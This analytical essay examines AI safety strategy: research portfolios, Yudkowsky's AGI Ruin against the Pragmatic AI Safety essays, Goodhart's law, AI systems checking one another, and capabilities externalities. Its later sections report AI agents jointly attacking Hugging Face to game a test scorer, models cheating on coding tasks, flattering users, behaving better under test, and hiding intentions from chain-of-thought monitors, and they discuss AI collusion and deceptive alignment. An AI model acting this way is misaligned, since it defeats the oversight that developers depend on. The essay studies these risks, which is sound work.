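An engineer looking for a root cause would find the gap in the test's defences and close it. The dates suggest a further problem, which in Leveson's model would be a problem with feedback. For a week after the attack ended, OpenAI had not established that its own test had got out. The people running the test also had a wrong process model if they believed that the agents were working separately. In the series' terms, this looks like a lack of sensitivity to operations, though that is an inference from the published timeline. Barrett and colleagues had excluded interactions among several AI agents from their analysis, so even the new work on STPA did not cover a case like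 this.

Investigators could also ask whether there had been earlier signs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the *Challenger* disaster partly by what she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers had seen damaged O-rings after earlier flights, but each shuttle had come back safely, so they gradually accepted the damage. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which cites an OpenAI report on the Hugging Face incident, applies her idea to AI companies. Whenever an agent misbehaves in a test and no harm follows, developers are similarly tempted to accept the misbehaviour.

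OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). So competition does not always stop a leading company from accepting a delay. But this delay was short, and OpenAI paused only after its agents had attacked another company.

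## The case for spreading research across many approaches

If accidents have many contributing factors, people who want to prevent them can work on many things at once. In *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, Woodside and Hendrycks used this idea to advise safety researchers on what to study and donors on what to fund. They wanted the field to support several lines of research, along with less obvious work such as recruiting.

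### Direct and indirect impact

People who plan or fund alignment research often ask how a project directly reduces existential risk, and they expect a short chain of events from the project's success to a safer AI system. Woodside and Hendrycks thought the question well-intentioned but too narrow, because anyone who relies on it will reject projects with diffuse effects. For example, a programme that brings new people into safety research may greatly increase the number of people who can solve technical problems, even though it solves none itself. Woodside and Hendrycks compared the search for one safety mechanism to the belief that computer security is all about firewalls.

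Most of their examples came from outside AI. Fewer children die in richer countries, although nobody can credit a particular child's survival to national income. A smoker's cancer may have another cause, but avoiding cigarettes is still a good way to avoid cancer. For AI, they listed better public reasoning, more concern about rare disasters, a wider circle of moral concern, and keeping malevolent people out of power.

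Researchers know that smoking is harmful because they could compare many smokers with many non-smokers. Woodside and Hendrycks admitted that this is impossible for existential risk, since no one could collect data after an existential catastrophe. They proposed relying on factors that had helped in similar contexts. But this requires deciding which contexts are similar, and safety engineers disagree even about whether lessons from aircraft carriers apply to other organisations. The examples show that diffuse causes can be powerful, but not that any particular one matters for AI. Asking for a chain of events from research to reduced risk is a crude way to screen projects, but a donor who stops asking for one needs a better method.

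Woodside and Hendrycks saw part of this danger and warned that research only loosely connected to its purpose can drift away from it, especially when the researchers never shared that purpose. Even researchers who started out worried about existential risk may come to care about a substitute goal, such as a good benchmark score. Woodside and Hendrycks therefore wanted researchers and grant-makers who did care about existential risk to keep checking that the work was still relevant. The need for checking limits how fast the field can grow in the way they hoped, because every recruit who comes for the interesting problems adds to the work of a small group of checkers.

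### The portfolio argument

Woodside and Hendrycks accepted that an individual researcher, who can master only a few subjects, may do best to specialise in the approach with the highest expected value. They thought it would be a mistake for a whole field to do the same, because the field would have nothing else if that approach failed. This can happen without anyone planning it, because researchers who make similar judgments about what is most important will crowd into the same few areas. Woodside and Hendrycks thought safety researchers had done this with reinforcement learning.

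The Pragmatic AI Safety essays compare the field to an investor who spreads money over many assets. They argue that when uncertainty is highest, a field should improve its general strengths, such as its supply of talent. When uncertainty is slightly lower, it should also make a few big bets and many small ones. The essays add that a few grants will probably produce most of the benefit. Since nobody can reliably pick those grants in advance, they recommend making many grants that each have a reasonable chance of being among them.

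Spreading the work also lets researchers act before they settle their disagreements. Some expect AI to improve gradually and others expect a sudden jump. If the field supports work suited to each possibility, researchers can spend less time defending intuitions that are hard to put into words.

Woodside and Hendrycks also argued that neglected problems often come to require disproportionately more effort. Suppose the effort needed to deal with a problem is the square of the number of years since anyone last worked on it. A field that waits four years needs 16 units of effort, while one that works on the problem every year needs 1 unit each time, or 4 in all. This is a good reason to start early on problems that behave this way. Others take less effort if left until later, because better tools arrive or the old methods turn out to be useless. Woodside and Hendrycks concede in the same essay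 that studying empirical alignment before deep learning would have been of little use, so waiting would have saved effort in that case.

"Pragmatic AI Safety" argues that the field should not fund everything, because some popular research topics may do nothing to reduce existential risk, even if their advocates claim otherwise. To exclude those topics, a grant-maker still has to ask how a project would reduce existential risk, but can accept an indirect effect.

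### Success as a product

Woodside and Hendrycks gave a more mathematical reason for working on several things at once. Their fourth essay distinguished quantities that add from quantities that multiply. A researcher's output is closer to the product of judgment, ability and time than to their sum. Someone with excellent judgment and ability but no time to work will produce nothing, and more ability won't help.

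They thought AI safety had the same structure. A good technical method matters less if it is too expensive to use, if the company that builds the most advanced AI has a poor safety culture, or if somebody else releases an unsafe system. Suppose that a good outcome requires three conditions, that they are independent, and that their probabilities are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. These numbers are invented. The probability of success is

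0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036

Raising the strong factor from 0.9 to 1 gives

1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.040

Raising one of the weak factors from 0.2 to 0.3 gives

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.054

Both changes add 0.1 to one factor, but improving the weak factor raises the chance of success by 0.018, while perfecting the strong one raises it by only 0.004. In general, adding d to a factor x multiplies the product by 1 + d/x, so the same improvement helps more when x is small.

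The comparison assumes that raising any factor by 0.1 takes the same effort, but a factor may be weak because it is hard to improve. If raising the weak factor took ten times as many people as perfecting the strong one, it would be better to work on the strong one, because raising the weak one brings only 4.5 times the benefit. Woodside and Hendrycks also overstated the harm of neglect when they wrote that concentrating on one factor means "essentially setting everything else to zero". Researchers who ignore safety culture leave it at its present level, 0.2 in the example, and a regulator may improve it without them.

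A more important limit is that the product describes conditions that must all hold. Technical safety and a careful company may both be necessary, so the model is a good argument for having some people work on each. Two rival technical methods are different, because if either works, the field can do without the other. The model is therefore little help in deciding how many technical approaches the field should pursue. Woodside and Hendrycks also recommended overlapping safeguards, so that a second measure can help if the first fails. With such backups, the probabilities of failure multiply instead, and spreading people out is not always best.

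### The objection from variance

A commenter on the Alignment Forum who worked on interpretability thought the comparison with investing was mistaken. Investors will accept a lower average return to get a steadier one. Safety researchers presumably want the lowest possible probability of catastrophe, so they have no reason to accept a higher one in exchange for steadier results.

The objection is even stronger if the only outcomes that count are catastrophe and survival. If the probability of catastrophe is p, and catastrophe counts as 1 and survival as 0, the variance is p × (1 − p). This depends only on p, so the field cannot reduce the variance without changing the probability of catastrophe.

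The commenter proposed asking how much each additional person would contribute in each area. The first few people in a new area may make one another more productive, because it is very hard to do research alone, but later arrivals add less. AI safety was so small compared with machine learning that the commenter was unsure when that decline would begin. Comparative advantage also matters. The commenter had been much more productive at interpretability than at anything else, and moving such a person to another area for the sake of balance would waste their ability.

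The commenter also suggested that alignment work might reduce the risk only once it is fully mature. In that case, it might be right to put everyone on whichever path seems most likely to lead to AGI. Even so, the commenter probably agreed with Woodside and Hendrycks that a diverse portfolio was a good idea, because researchers learn which approaches are promising by trying them. The commenter rejected the argument from finance and the suggestion that the conclusion was obvious.

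### Ten researchers and two approaches

Two invented examples show that the best way to divide researchers between approaches depends on what an extra researcher contributes. In both, a field has ten equally skilled researchers to split between approaches A and B, and the only goal is the highest probability of success.

In the first example, each researcher on A cuts the remaining probability of failure by 10%, and each researcher on B cuts it by 5%. With a researchers on A and b on B,

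probability of failure = 0.9^a × 0.95^b

If all ten work on A, the probability of failure is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so they succeed 65% of the time. If they split evenly, the probability of failure is 0.9^5 × 0.95^5, or about 0.46, and they succeed only 54% of the time, so the field should put everyone on A.

In the second example, approach A can work with probability 0.5 and approach B with probability 0.4, independently of each other. If an approach can work, n researchers working on it succeed with probability 1 − 0.7^n. Otherwise, they achieve nothing.

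| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 49% | 0% | 49% |
| 5 | 5 | 42% | 33% | 61% |

The field should now split its researchers between approaches, even though A is still the better one and splitting them doesn't sacrifice expected value to reduce variance. The commenter was therefore right that the comparison with finance gives a bad reason for diversifying, but Woodside and Hendrycks can reach the same conclusion without it.

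The answer changes because the second example assumes that everyone working on an approach can fail together. In the first example, the tenth researcher on A cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion as the first. In the second, A's chance of success can't exceed 50%, however many researchers work on it. The first five already bring it to 42%, so another five on A add only 7 percentage points, while five on B add 19.

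The second example also depends on the two approaches failing for at least partly different reasons. If B can work only when A can, and the other numbers stay the same, the even split succeeds just 47% of the time, slightly less than putting everyone on A. If A and B can never both work, the split succeeds 75% of the time. Woodside and Hendrycks wrote that researchers can diversify as long as the answers to the big questions "are not highly negatively correlated". In this example, however, negative correlation makes diversifying more attractive, and positive correlation can remove its advantage. They may have been thinking of cases where work that helps under one answer does harm under another, which would be a good reason for caution.

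Correlated failure is a practical worry in AI safety. Benchmarks for honesty and for power-seeking, for example, can both fail if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves well because of it. A funder who supports ten such benchmarks has a less diverse portfolio than it seems. A project that examines the model's internal activity might add more than another benchmark would, even if it looks less promising by itself.

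The commenter's point about the first few people in an area can also reverse the result. If neither approach could produce anything with fewer than eight researchers, splitting the ten evenly would achieve nothing. Comparative advantage, by contrast, could justify a split even in the first example if some of the ten were much better at B.

### Who has to do the spreading

Woodside and Hendrycks distinguished sharply between individuals, who may bet on the best approach, and the field, which should not. The distinction is less sharp once individuals consider what others are doing. Suppose that in the second example nine researchers already work on A and nobody works on B. A tenth would raise the overall chance of success by 0.6 percentage points by joining A and by about 6 points by starting on B. Someone who wants to do the most good will therefore choose B, which makes the field more diverse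 without anyone having set out to diversify it.

A participant in an EA Forum discussion about dividing money between causes argued that diminishing returns matter to a movement as a whole, but that a single donor usually gives too little to change them and can give everything to the cause where the next pound does the most good. Crowding becomes a problem when people choose the approach that looks best overall and forget how many others have chosen it.

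Individuals can do this only if they know who is working on what and roughly where the returns are falling. A large grant-maker can see more of the field than a student and is big enough to change it. This is probably the best practical case for what Hendrycks's textbook, in its *Conclusion* on complex systems, calls "ongoing, coordinated efforts".

A small field may have little need to spread out further. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the EA Forum, estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world. About seven of them were on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, which worked on aligning AI systems more capable than people. According to the post, many of the others did theory that had little to do with real models, and most of the rest did work that was only "vaguely related" or used techniques that would predictably fail on superhuman systems. If this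 is accurate, much of the field had drifted in the way Woodside and Hendrycks feared, and sending more people to the central problem would have helped more than opening new areas.

But such a shift can fit the portfolio argument, since a portfolio with almost nothing in its most important area is badly balanced. Seven people have also probably not done all the useful work on a problem that size. Woodside and Hendrycks wanted many more people to work on safety research, and in a larger field, each new person joining any one approach is more likely to add less than earlier ones did.

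## The argument against planning for an unlimited adversary

Some alignment researchers reject safety methods that they think would fail against an AI system with unlimited abilities. Woodside and Hendrycks called this asymptotic reasoning, or thinking in the limit, and criticised it in their fourth essay.

Assuming an all-powerful AI can lead to despair or complacency. A researcher may dismiss a safeguard because an infinitely powerful adversary would get past it, or see no need to teach AI systems about ethics because a sufficiently intelligent system will understand ethics anyway. Woodside and Hendrycks rejected both arguments. They granted that the assumption can be a useful exercise, but did not want every research agenda to start there.

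### The case for assuming the worst

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had recommended the exercise as a design test. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), he asked designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would then do harm, he wanted them to treat that as a bug, however unlikely the sudden jump in power. He compared them to NASA engineers, who would fix a rocket's software if a certain alignment of four planets would crash it, even if that alignment were not due for a hundred years.

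Yudkowsky's example of a failing design was an AI whose programmers watch for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button if they see one. The design works only if they have time to react. He preferred an AI that detects its own new abilities and stops until somebody approves them. He also allowed precautions that depend on the AI's limits, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, but only as a second line of defence. Using the test this way helps find hidden assumptions, though it doesn't show how to build a system that passes. It is more sensible than the habit that Woodside and Hendrycks described.

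Yudkowsky published a much darker argument in June 2022, within weeks of the fourth essay. *AGI Ruin*, subtitled "A List of Lethalities", has dozens of numbered points, but the main argument is fairly short:

1. Somebody will build an AI capable of overpowering humanity, because the hardware is widely available and one developer's restraint does not bind the others.
2. Developers have to do their training and testing on weaker systems, whose failures people can survive.
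3. Some dangerous behaviour may first appear in stronger systems. An AI has no real option of defeating its makers until it is able to.
4. Safety that developers achieved with weak systems therefore has to carry over to conditions that nobody has tested.
5. If it does not carry over, everyone dies and nobody can correct the mistake.

Yudkowsky called this the "first critical try" and thought most of the danger came from it. He expected that people with unlimited retries would work out the answer within a hundred years. He insisted that he was not asking for proof or perfect alignment, and he would have accepted a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Woodside and Hendrycks aimed several of their replies at researchers who want a guarantee, so those replies do not apply to Yudkowsky.

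The worry that a capable optimiser will find any flaw is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that one plan in a million gets past a safeguard and does harm. Someone who tries 1,000 plans at random will find a harmful one with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.001

or 0.1%. A system that can go through 10 million plans will find one with a probability above 99.99%. A flaw that is very rare in ordinary use can thus be almost certain to matter once something searches for it. But the sum assumes that nobody repairs the safeguard during the search and that failed attempts cost nothing, and Woodside and Hendrycks disputed both assumptions.

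### What Goodhart's law implies

Goodhart's law states that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise it. The economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in the 1970s. Some alignment researchers conclude from it that any objective will end in disaster if an AI pursues it hard enough. Woodside and Hendrycks replied that Goodhart described a tendency, and they rejected the stronger version because it would mean that nobody could ever direct a strong AI safely. They also pointed out that the law concerns proxies, such as the number of people smiling, and not the good that the proxies stand for.

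A simple model shows what is at stake. Let a plan's score on the proxy be P = V + E, where V is its real value and E is an error. If V and E are independent, centred on zero and follow the usual bell curve, then among plans that score p,

average V = p × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

where var is the variance. If the variance of V is three times that of E, the average plan is worth three quarters of its score. An AI that doubles the score also doubles the real value it can expect, so the proxy exaggerates but remains useful.

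Suppose the plans also include one in a million that scores 1,000 but is worth nothing, because it tampers with the scoring. A weak optimiser will probably never find it, but a strong one will find it and prefer it to every other plan, making the proxy worthless. Whether a measure collapses therefore depends on what kind of errors it contains, as Woodside and Hendrycks maintained. But *AGI Ruin* describes an error of this damaging kind. When people supply an AI's reward, the AI can get a high reward by deceiving or replacing them, and no improvement in the wording of the objective removes that possibility.

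Woodside and Hendrycks concluded that as AI systems get better at optimising, developers must make the proxy more accurate or its errors harder to exploit, and they expected this work to be continuous. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped to develop RLHF, took a similar position in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to Yudkowsky. He agreed that there is probably no reward function that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily intelligent AI optimise as hard as it could. He was most optimistic about rewards that become smarter alongside the AI.

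A more recent commenter on LessWrong proposed a way to do this. Each model would judge its successor, with extra computing time to make up for being weaker, and developers would keep updating their detectors during training. The commenter thought that if the first model is already more or less aligned, this process reinforces itself and Goodhart's law describes it poorly. The argument depends heavily on that condition, because a judge with a slight bias could pass it on.

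### Using some systems to check others

Woodside and Hendrycks's second reply was that an optimiser seldom acts alone. Large companies pursue profit, sometimes by unsavoury means, but in many societies they do not have their rivals' managers assassinated, because governments punish murder. The framers of the United States constitution expected officials to be ambitious and set their ambitions against one another. Woodside and Hendrycks wanted similar checks among AI systems, and suggested watchdogs, lie detectors, filters that block attempts to gain power, and artificial consciences.

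The Pragmatic AI Safety essays argue that asymptotic reasoning usually takes only one side's capabilities to the limit. If the attacking AI becomes enormously capable, the defending AI may too. The outcome depends on their relative capabilities and how fast each is improving. The essays therefore call for research that raises the rate at which safety improves with more data and computation, relative to the rate for general capabilities.

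According to the essay, this can work only if the systems do not collude and no single one is orders of magnitude more intelligent or powerful than all the others, because nobody could expect to restrain such a system. Woodside and Hendrycks considered collusion the more serious concern and hoped that work on AI honesty would make it less likely.

Yudkowsky's side denies that either condition will hold. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* predicts that once developers can build an AI with general scientific and engineering ability, it will probably vastly outperform human intelligence, either immediately or very quickly. One system could then be far ahead before anyone built another as capable. *AGI Ruin* adds that several superintelligences (systems far beyond human ability) would have good reason to cooperate and leave humanity out. In its example, one AI designs a machine and another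 checks the design for hidden dangers. The designer promises the checker half the universe if the design is approved. Each AI can verify the other's promises by reasoning about its code, which people cannot do.

Christiano expected AI systems to improve more gradually. He thought that before any system could defeat humanity with exotic technology, less capable ones would have either transformed research or caused a disaster by more ordinary means. He also argued that verifying work is much easier than producing it in almost every field, which would help a checker evaluate a system more capable than itself.

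Woodside and Hendrycks tried to put the burden of proof on their opponents. They wrote that anyone who rejects counteracting systems may have to claim that attackers must always be stronger, or that the systems will necessarily collude. That standard is too high, because a sceptic only has to think one of these is fairly likely.

Some of their examples are also weaker than others. A government can stop companies from killing people because it is much stronger than any company, whereas an AI watchdog might be weaker than the system it watches. The constitution is a better comparison, since no branch of government can overpower the rest. But the officials in every branch are humans who need a functioning society, which AI systems may not need.

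A commenter on the EA Forum objected that a group of AI systems monitoring one another is one more thing to align. This is true, but a monitor has a narrower job. It needs no concept of a good future if it can recognise an attempt to copy a model's weights to an outside server. The harder problem is making sure it reports what it detects.

### Rules, standards and the intelligent judge

Woodside and Hendrycks quoted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about AI, on what he calls the loophole principle. People have written tax law for 6,000 years, and companies still find ways around it. Russell concluded that fences and rules won't contain something more intelligent than whoever made them.

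Woodside and Hendrycks answered with the legal distinction between rules and standards. A rule, such as a deadline for tax returns, is clear and can be known in advance. A standard, such as "act reasonably" or "act in good faith", requires someone to judge the particular case. They argued that loopholes are a weakness of rules. When a murderer goes free, it is usually because the court lacked evidence or misread it, and seldom because of a gap in the definition of homicide. Older computer programs could follow only rules, but neural networks can learn vague concepts, so an AI judge could apply standards to another AI.

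The essays wrongly described tax law as consisting entirely of rules. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court refused a tax advantage to a woman who had followed the letter of the statute, because her transaction had no business purpose. American courts have applied standards of this kind ever since. These standards have closed many schemes that rules alone would have allowed, but tax avoidance remains a large industry, so the correction helps both sides of the argument.

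A standard also moves the weak point from the wording of the law to the judge. An AI that cannot find a loophole can try to deceive whoever decides the case, and neural networks are easy to fool with inputs designed for the purpose. Woodside and Hendrycks acknowledged that standards can restrain an optimiser only if it is not too much more intelligent than the judiciary.

### Raising the cost of an attack

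The fourth reply came from computer security. People rely on RSA, an encryption method that protects much of the internet, because breaking it would take too much computing power, even though nobody has proved that it is unbreakable. Security engineers and military planners, who face intelligent enemies, try to make the most serious attacks take more resources than they are worth. They rarely look for a defence that makes every failure impossible. They also use defence in depth, or several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets through one still meets the next.

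Woodside and Hendrycks wanted safety researchers to ask whether a measure improves the present situation, instead of whether it solves everything. Their layers of defense included robustness, anomaly detection, ethical understanding and safety culture. They also wanted to make safety features cheaper so that developers would be more likely to use them.

Suppose that a misaligned AI gains G if an attack succeeds and loses L if it fails, and that it succeeds with probability s. It does better by attacking only if

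s × G > (1 − s) × L

or, put another way, if s is greater than L / (G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, the AI should attack only when its chance is better than even. More layers reduce s, so they can deter an attack as well as stop one. But an AI that expects its developers to replace it next month has little to lose. With L close to zero, almost any chance of success is good enough. Human criminals usually have more to fear than that.

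Layers of safeguards also protect less well against an intelligent opponent than against accidents. Accidents can still defeat several safeguards at once, as at Bhopal, where cost-cutting had disabled them. But an attacker can look for an approach that all the safeguards miss, even if they fail at different times in ordinary use.

Woodside and Hendrycks objected on practical grounds to research that starts by assuming a superintelligence. Because nobody knows what kind of system it will be, researchers get little feedback on their progress. They may plan to add safety measures to a finished superintelligence when they could have built safety into earlier systems. They may also overlook nearer dangers, such as an AI that exceeds people only at designing biological weapons but could still cause an existential catastrophe. Such research also does little to change the attitudes of the engineers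 who will build powerful AI.

Woodside and Hendrycks also doubted that a mathematical proof of safety would be conclusive. In the nineteenth century Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for years before one of them found a flaw. Even a proof has to survive scrutiny over time, so they wanted safety work to begin early. Yudkowsky could accept most of this. He agreed that nobody was close to a proof, but he objected that the alternatives would fail as well.

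### From 99.9% to 99.99% safe

Woodside and Hendrycks wrote that going from 99.9% safe to 99.99% safe is highly valuable, all else being equal, and that steady gains of this kind would lengthen civilisation's expected lifespan. They did not give a period for the percentages. If they are the chances of surviving each year, and if the years are independent, the chance of surviving n years is the yearly chance raised to the power n:

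| Chance of surviving each year | Chance of surviving 100 years | Average time to a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 1,000 years |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 10,000 years |

Cutting the annual risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point lowers the risk over a century from about 9.5% to 1%. On these assumptions, Woodside and Hendrycks were clearly right, and it would be a serious mistake for a researcher to dismiss the improvement because some risk remained.

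The sum depends on spreading the risk evenly over many years. Suppose instead that 99 of the years are ordinary, and that in the other one a company deploys a system that decides everything, with a 50% chance of going well. At 99.9% for each ordinary year, the chance of surviving the century is

0.999^99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.45

Raising the chance for each ordinary year to 99.99% brings the overall probability to about 0.50. Raising the chance for the decisive deployment from 50% to 60% instead brings it to about 0.54, so a tenfold reduction in everyday risk now helps less than a modest improvement in the decisive deployment.

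Woodside and Hendrycks had answered the objection that humanity has only one chance. They argued that although extinction either happens or does not, its probability for a particular deployment can be anywhere between zero and one, and careful work can lower it. This is correct, and it shows that partial progress has value even with a single try; Yudkowsky, too, would have welcomed better odds.

This argument leaves a problem of measurement, however. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, an engineer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, and those trials have to resemble real use. A developer could run that many with an ordinary product. But nobody can run even one realistic trial of an AI that has a genuine chance to seize power, because giving it that chance would already amount to deploying it. The 99.99% reliability that a company measures in ordinary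 tests may therefore be weak evidence of how reliably the AI would behave when people's survival depends on it.

### Whether failures give warning

The dispute is about whether dangerous AI systems fail in ways that people can notice, understand and correct before one causes a failure they can't recover from. Constant correction can work only if people have the chance to learn from earlier failures.

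Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he accused Yudkowsky of blurring this with a claim he rejected, that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. The accusation is a little unfair, since *AGI Ruin* states that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. The two men actually disagreed about how much of that information would still apply to stronger ones.

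Yudkowsky expected a sharp break, and his main example was an AI that pretends to be aligned in order to deceive its developers. He reasoned that if this problem appears about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, roughly half of them will first show up after the deception has begun. Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all of them and hope that the laboratory solutions carried over.

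Christiano answered that developers will keep training AI systems as the systems gradually become more intelligent, so no single leap is necessary. He added that training rewards impressive performance, so an AI would find it hard to hide its abilities for long, and that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, the later problems hardly matter, and if they succeed, they can see the later problems and work on those. This is a good reply to the counting argument, provided that researchers can tell a real solution from one that has only taught the AI to deceive better.

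Christiano's concession that companies can probably make valuable AI products without solving alignment hurts the optimistic case more. People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but if companies can succeed without solving this one, warnings might change very little. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions than for science, which fits the series' emphasis on safety culture. Woodside and Hendrycks had also quoted the economist Milton Friedman's remark that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas lying around, which suggests that a warning is more useful if somebody has already built and tested the remedy.

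John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, accepted that trial and error might succeed but still thought it was the wrong thing to work on. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he argued that humanity probably survives if people can see AI's problems and keep fixing them, so researchers who want to reduce the risk should prepare for the cases where that process fails. He added in a comment that companies will fix such problems anyway, because their customers complain and their engineers notice faults.

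Wentworth's conclusion follows only if extra research makes almost no difference where trial and error can work. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it can work, and that more research would raise the chance of survival in that case from 80% to 90%. That adds 6 percentage points overall. Research aimed at the other 40% of cases would have to raise survival there from zero to 15% to do as much good. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that Wentworth needed a claim about what companies will do unprompted. Companies fix the faults that customers see, and they have little reason to spend money on faults that a model hides from customers.

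*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later reply to Wentworth, asks whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully work towards one that accepts it fully. The reply defends gradual correction and takes this possibility seriously, but predicts that an attempt to build a superintelligence of this kind would probably fail.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

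By the autumn of 2026, AI systems had shown many warning signs. Models cheated on programming tasks, flattered their users and behaved better when they recognised a test. Yudkowsky's example of deception had appeared in a mild form long before any system could overpower humanity, and researchers were able to experiment on it. A reader of *AGI Ruin* might have expected worse. But a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test also makes later warnings less reliable, which is how Yudkowsky expected the warnings to stop.

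Results on AI monitors also support both sides. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks, so a checker does not have to be as capable as the system it checks. The monitor read the reasoning the stronger model wrote down before acting, which worked much better than watching its actions alone. The researchers then penalised a model during training whenever the monitor objected to its reasoning. The model learned to leave its intentions out of the reasoning and often went on cheating. *AGI Ruin* had predicted this three years earlier: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the monitor's verdicts out of training, but then they have to resist the most obvious way of fixing what the monitor finds.

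*Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites separate efforts to train models to confess and to report their own misbehaviour. Such reports could add a safeguard that fails for different reasons than an outside monitor does, though an AI that is deliberately deceiving its developers has an obvious reason not to confess.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is relevant to collusion because hundreds of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents took part in it together. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. They were pursuing a score, as Goodhart's law would suggest, and they cooperated without the elaborate bargaining in Yudkowsky's example. The agents were working on the same test, so the case does not show that a watchdog would side with the system it was watching, but it does make it harder to assume that separate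 AI systems will stay separate. Researchers have begun to study the problem directly, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites work on agents that hide messages to one another and on auditing groups of agents for collusion.

The incident was also a warning that left room for correction. OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to its own agents, which was soon enough to learn from a break-in but would be much too late if the break-in were the decisive failure.

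Whether correction can keep up increasingly depends on how much of the safety work AI systems do. Rohin Shah, in *rohinmshah's Shortform*, described Google DeepMind's safety plan as assuming that if AI greatly speeds up work on capabilities, it could speed up work on safety by a similar amount. One commenter on a forum post about automating alignment research doubted that safety would keep pace. Developers can check progress in capabilities against revenue or chip production and can recover from a failed attempt, but they have to judge alignment by fallible human opinion and may not recover from a mistake. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes an AI that largely wants to help, but whose drive to score well makes its safety work too careless to reduce the risk from later systems. The post calls this "somewhat similar to the current situation".

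## The rule against safety research that advances capabilities

The second pillar of PAIS is a rule about capabilities externalities, the general capabilities that safety research adds as a side effect. Woodside and Hendrycks wanted researchers to measure a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety, and to look for ways to improve safety that leave general capabilities roughly unchanged.

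Their list of general capabilities includes prediction, reasoning, planning, classification, efficiency, data compression, following clear instructions and being helpful, but not specialised uses such as climate modelling. Helpfulness is the most contentious item, because making a model helpful was a large part of what AI companies meant by alignment.

Woodside and Hendrycks admitted that safety and capabilities are hard to separate. A model that understands the world better can foresee more of the harm its actions might cause, but it can also cause more harm. They still thought good conduct and intelligence are different things, since a person can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind.

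The rule went against custom. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a forum post written during the debate over whether OpenAI should release GPT-2, described a near-consensus that safety researchers in mainstream machine learning need not worry much about advancing capabilities. The usual reason was that somebody else would do the same work within about six months. The post's writer mostly agreed, but suspected motivated reasoning and groupthink, and proposed that one to four people spend up to two years studying the question. Woodside and Hendrycks suggested a less laborious measurement that researchers could make for each new method.

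### Moving along the line, or lifting it

The fourth essay illustrates the measurement with a chart of image classifiers. The horizontal axis shows each method's accuracy on ImageNet, and the vertical axis shows how well it detects anomalies, which are images unlike anything in the training data. A detector scores each image for strangeness. Researchers grade the detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary image. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect detection gives 100%.

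Better classifiers in the chart also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a researcher can report progress on a safety problem just by building a better classifier. But the trend is so shallow that when Woodside and Hendrycks extended it to 100% accuracy, the AUROC was only about 88%. If the trend holds that far, a classifier that never mislabelled a photograph would still rank an ordinary image as more anomalous than a real anomaly about one time in eight. They concluded that general progress would not solve the problem and that researchers had to improve anomaly detection at every level of accuracy.

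Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the trend passes through 76% accuracy with 82% AUROC, and through 100% accuracy with 88% AUROC. Its slope is 6 / 24, or 0.25, so

AUROC on the trend = 82 + 0.25 × (accuracy − 76)

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC on the trend | Gain above the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 76 | 82 | 82 | 0 |
| A | 80 | 83 | 83 | 0 |
| B | 76 | 85 | 82 | 3 |
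| C | 80 | 86 | 83 | 3 |
| D | 70 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 3 |

Method A only moves the classifier along the line. Its inventor could truthfully claim better anomaly detection, but any other way of raising accuracy to 80% would have improved it as much. Method B raises anomaly detection above the line without changing accuracy, as the rule requires. C and D produce the same gain above the line, but C also makes the classifier more accurate, while D makes it less accurate, which Woodside and Hendrycks thought would discourage developers from using it. A researcher has to report the change in accuracy as well as the gain above the line, because that gain is the same for B, C and D.

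The test depends on how well it measures capabilities. ImageNet accuracy works fairly well because it predicts how a network will do on many other visual tasks. But the chart leaves out computing requirements, data requirements and ease of use, which Woodside and Hendrycks also mentioned. Any of these could make a method valuable to people building stronger systems. The chart also leaves out any capabilities advance that somebody else later develops from the idea.

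Woodside and Hendrycks thought that several fields of safety research already met this rule. Almost no paper on adversarial robustness had improved ordinary accuracy, and work on anomaly detection usually took a finished network and tried to get more information out of it. By contrast, pretraining, in which a network first learns from large amounts of unlabelled data, had improved several measures of robustness, although its inventors mainly wanted to improve general capabilities. So a researcher's intentions do not determine whether their work is safety or capabilities research. Woodside and Hendrycks wrote that a safety project that follows the existing trend between capabilities and safety may be indistinguishable from a capabilities project.

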